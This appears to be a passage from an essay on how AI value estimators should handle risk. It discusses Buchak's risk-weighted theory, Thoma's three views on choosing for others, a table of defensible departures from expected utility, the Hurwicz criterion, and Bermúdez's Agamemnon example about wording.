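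Buchak's theory helps with long shots but doesn't remove the problem. With r(p) = p², the one-in-a-billion chance is worth only 0.00001 lives, but a large enough prize would still make it the better choice. The same function gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a terrible outcome about twice its stated weight, which is a small change compared with how heavily it discounts the long shot.

A defender of expected utility can also accept the conclusion and blame the inputs. A person's or a model's estimate of "one in a billion" could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and any recommendation that depends on it is equally unreliable.

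### Whose attitude to risk?

If more than one attitude to risk is reasonable, someone has to pick one for the estimator. Clatterbuck and colleagues set out three views, which they take from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, about a person who takes risks on another's behalf:

- **Deferential:** adopt the beneficiary's attitude.
- **Permissive:** adopt any reasonable attitude, including your own.
- **Required:** adopt one particular attitude, whatever either of you prefers.

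They cite Buchak for a version of the required view. She argues that when we choose for several people, or for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should use the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. For the hospital's new patients, that might mean recommending the sure 30. The argument for this default is that imposing a risk on someone who would have refused it is worse than denying one to someone who would have taken it. The drawback is a much lower average if most patients would gladly have taken the risk.

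Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an AI system's attitude to risk should depend on its role. A *proxy*, such as an assistant that arranges meetings on someone's behalf, should copy that person's attitude. An *off-the-shelf tool* is meant to produce good results, so its developers may set or limit its attitude. They compare this with retirement savings, where a client who always invests cautiously will probably end up with less than a financial adviser could have earned. Some attitudes are also too reckless to copy, such as that of a driver who cuts across lanes of traffic.

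The deferential view requires evidence about the beneficiary, and choices about money are ambiguous evidence. In an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition. A curved utility for money could explain much of that caution, so the result doesn't show that these people would want extra caution about their welfare. An estimator that already uses curved utilities and then adds a cautious r may count the same caution twice.

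GPT-5.6 Sol assigned a gamble the same value for itself as for a person, which fits the required or the permissive view better than the deferential one. Developers could keep all three views available by having the estimator score only outcomes and applying r in separate code, where a user or regulator can see and change it.

### Which departures can be defended?

The table lists the departures roughly from the most to the least defensible.

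| Departure | Best defence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on bad outcomes, including some certainty effects | Buchak's theory, or regret as part of the outcome | Sure losses, and lower averages over many cases |
| Ignoring tiny probabilities | Enormous prizes no longer decide everything | Small risks to many people add up |
| Extra weight on small chances of good outcomes | An r that rises steeply near zero | Looks the same as misjudging the probabilities |
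| Ignoring stated probabilities | A rule for complete ignorance | The text gives the probabilities |
| Valuing a lottery above one that is never worse | None | Accepts less for certain, whatever the utilities |
| Changing the score with the wording | Some descriptions bring out different reasons | Most wordings add no reason |

It is hard to tell whether an estimator that overweights long shots is making a mistake, because Buchak's formula permits that weighting. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that deliberate risk weighting is difficult to distinguish from simple errors about probability. If the estimator learned the pattern from human raters who misjudged small chances, describing it as a risk attitude doesn't justify it.

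The probability-blind estimator from the illness example follows a recognised rule, the *Hurwicz criterion*, which values an option at a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. Decision theorists proposed this rule for people who know nothing about the probabilities, so it does not justify ignoring probabilities that the text states.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has made the strongest case that a rational person's preferences can depend on wording. His best-known example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his people, and failing his people to murdering his daughter, though he knows that the first and last are the same act. Bermúdez argues that each description highlights real reasons that the other does not, so a rational person can value the act differently under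 each.

The reply is that Agamemnon has all of these reasons at once. He knows both descriptions are true, so he should weigh his duty to the goddess and his duty to his daughter together and either reach one valuation or admit that he can't compare them. Bermúdez can answer that there is no neutral description under which to weigh them. That may be true of Agamemnon, but it is much less plausible for a treatment that helps 60% of patients and fails 40%. Each number follows from the other by subtraction, and neither draws attention to a value that the other leaves out. An estimator also usually receives only one description, so unlike Agamemnon it can't evaluate the option under both.
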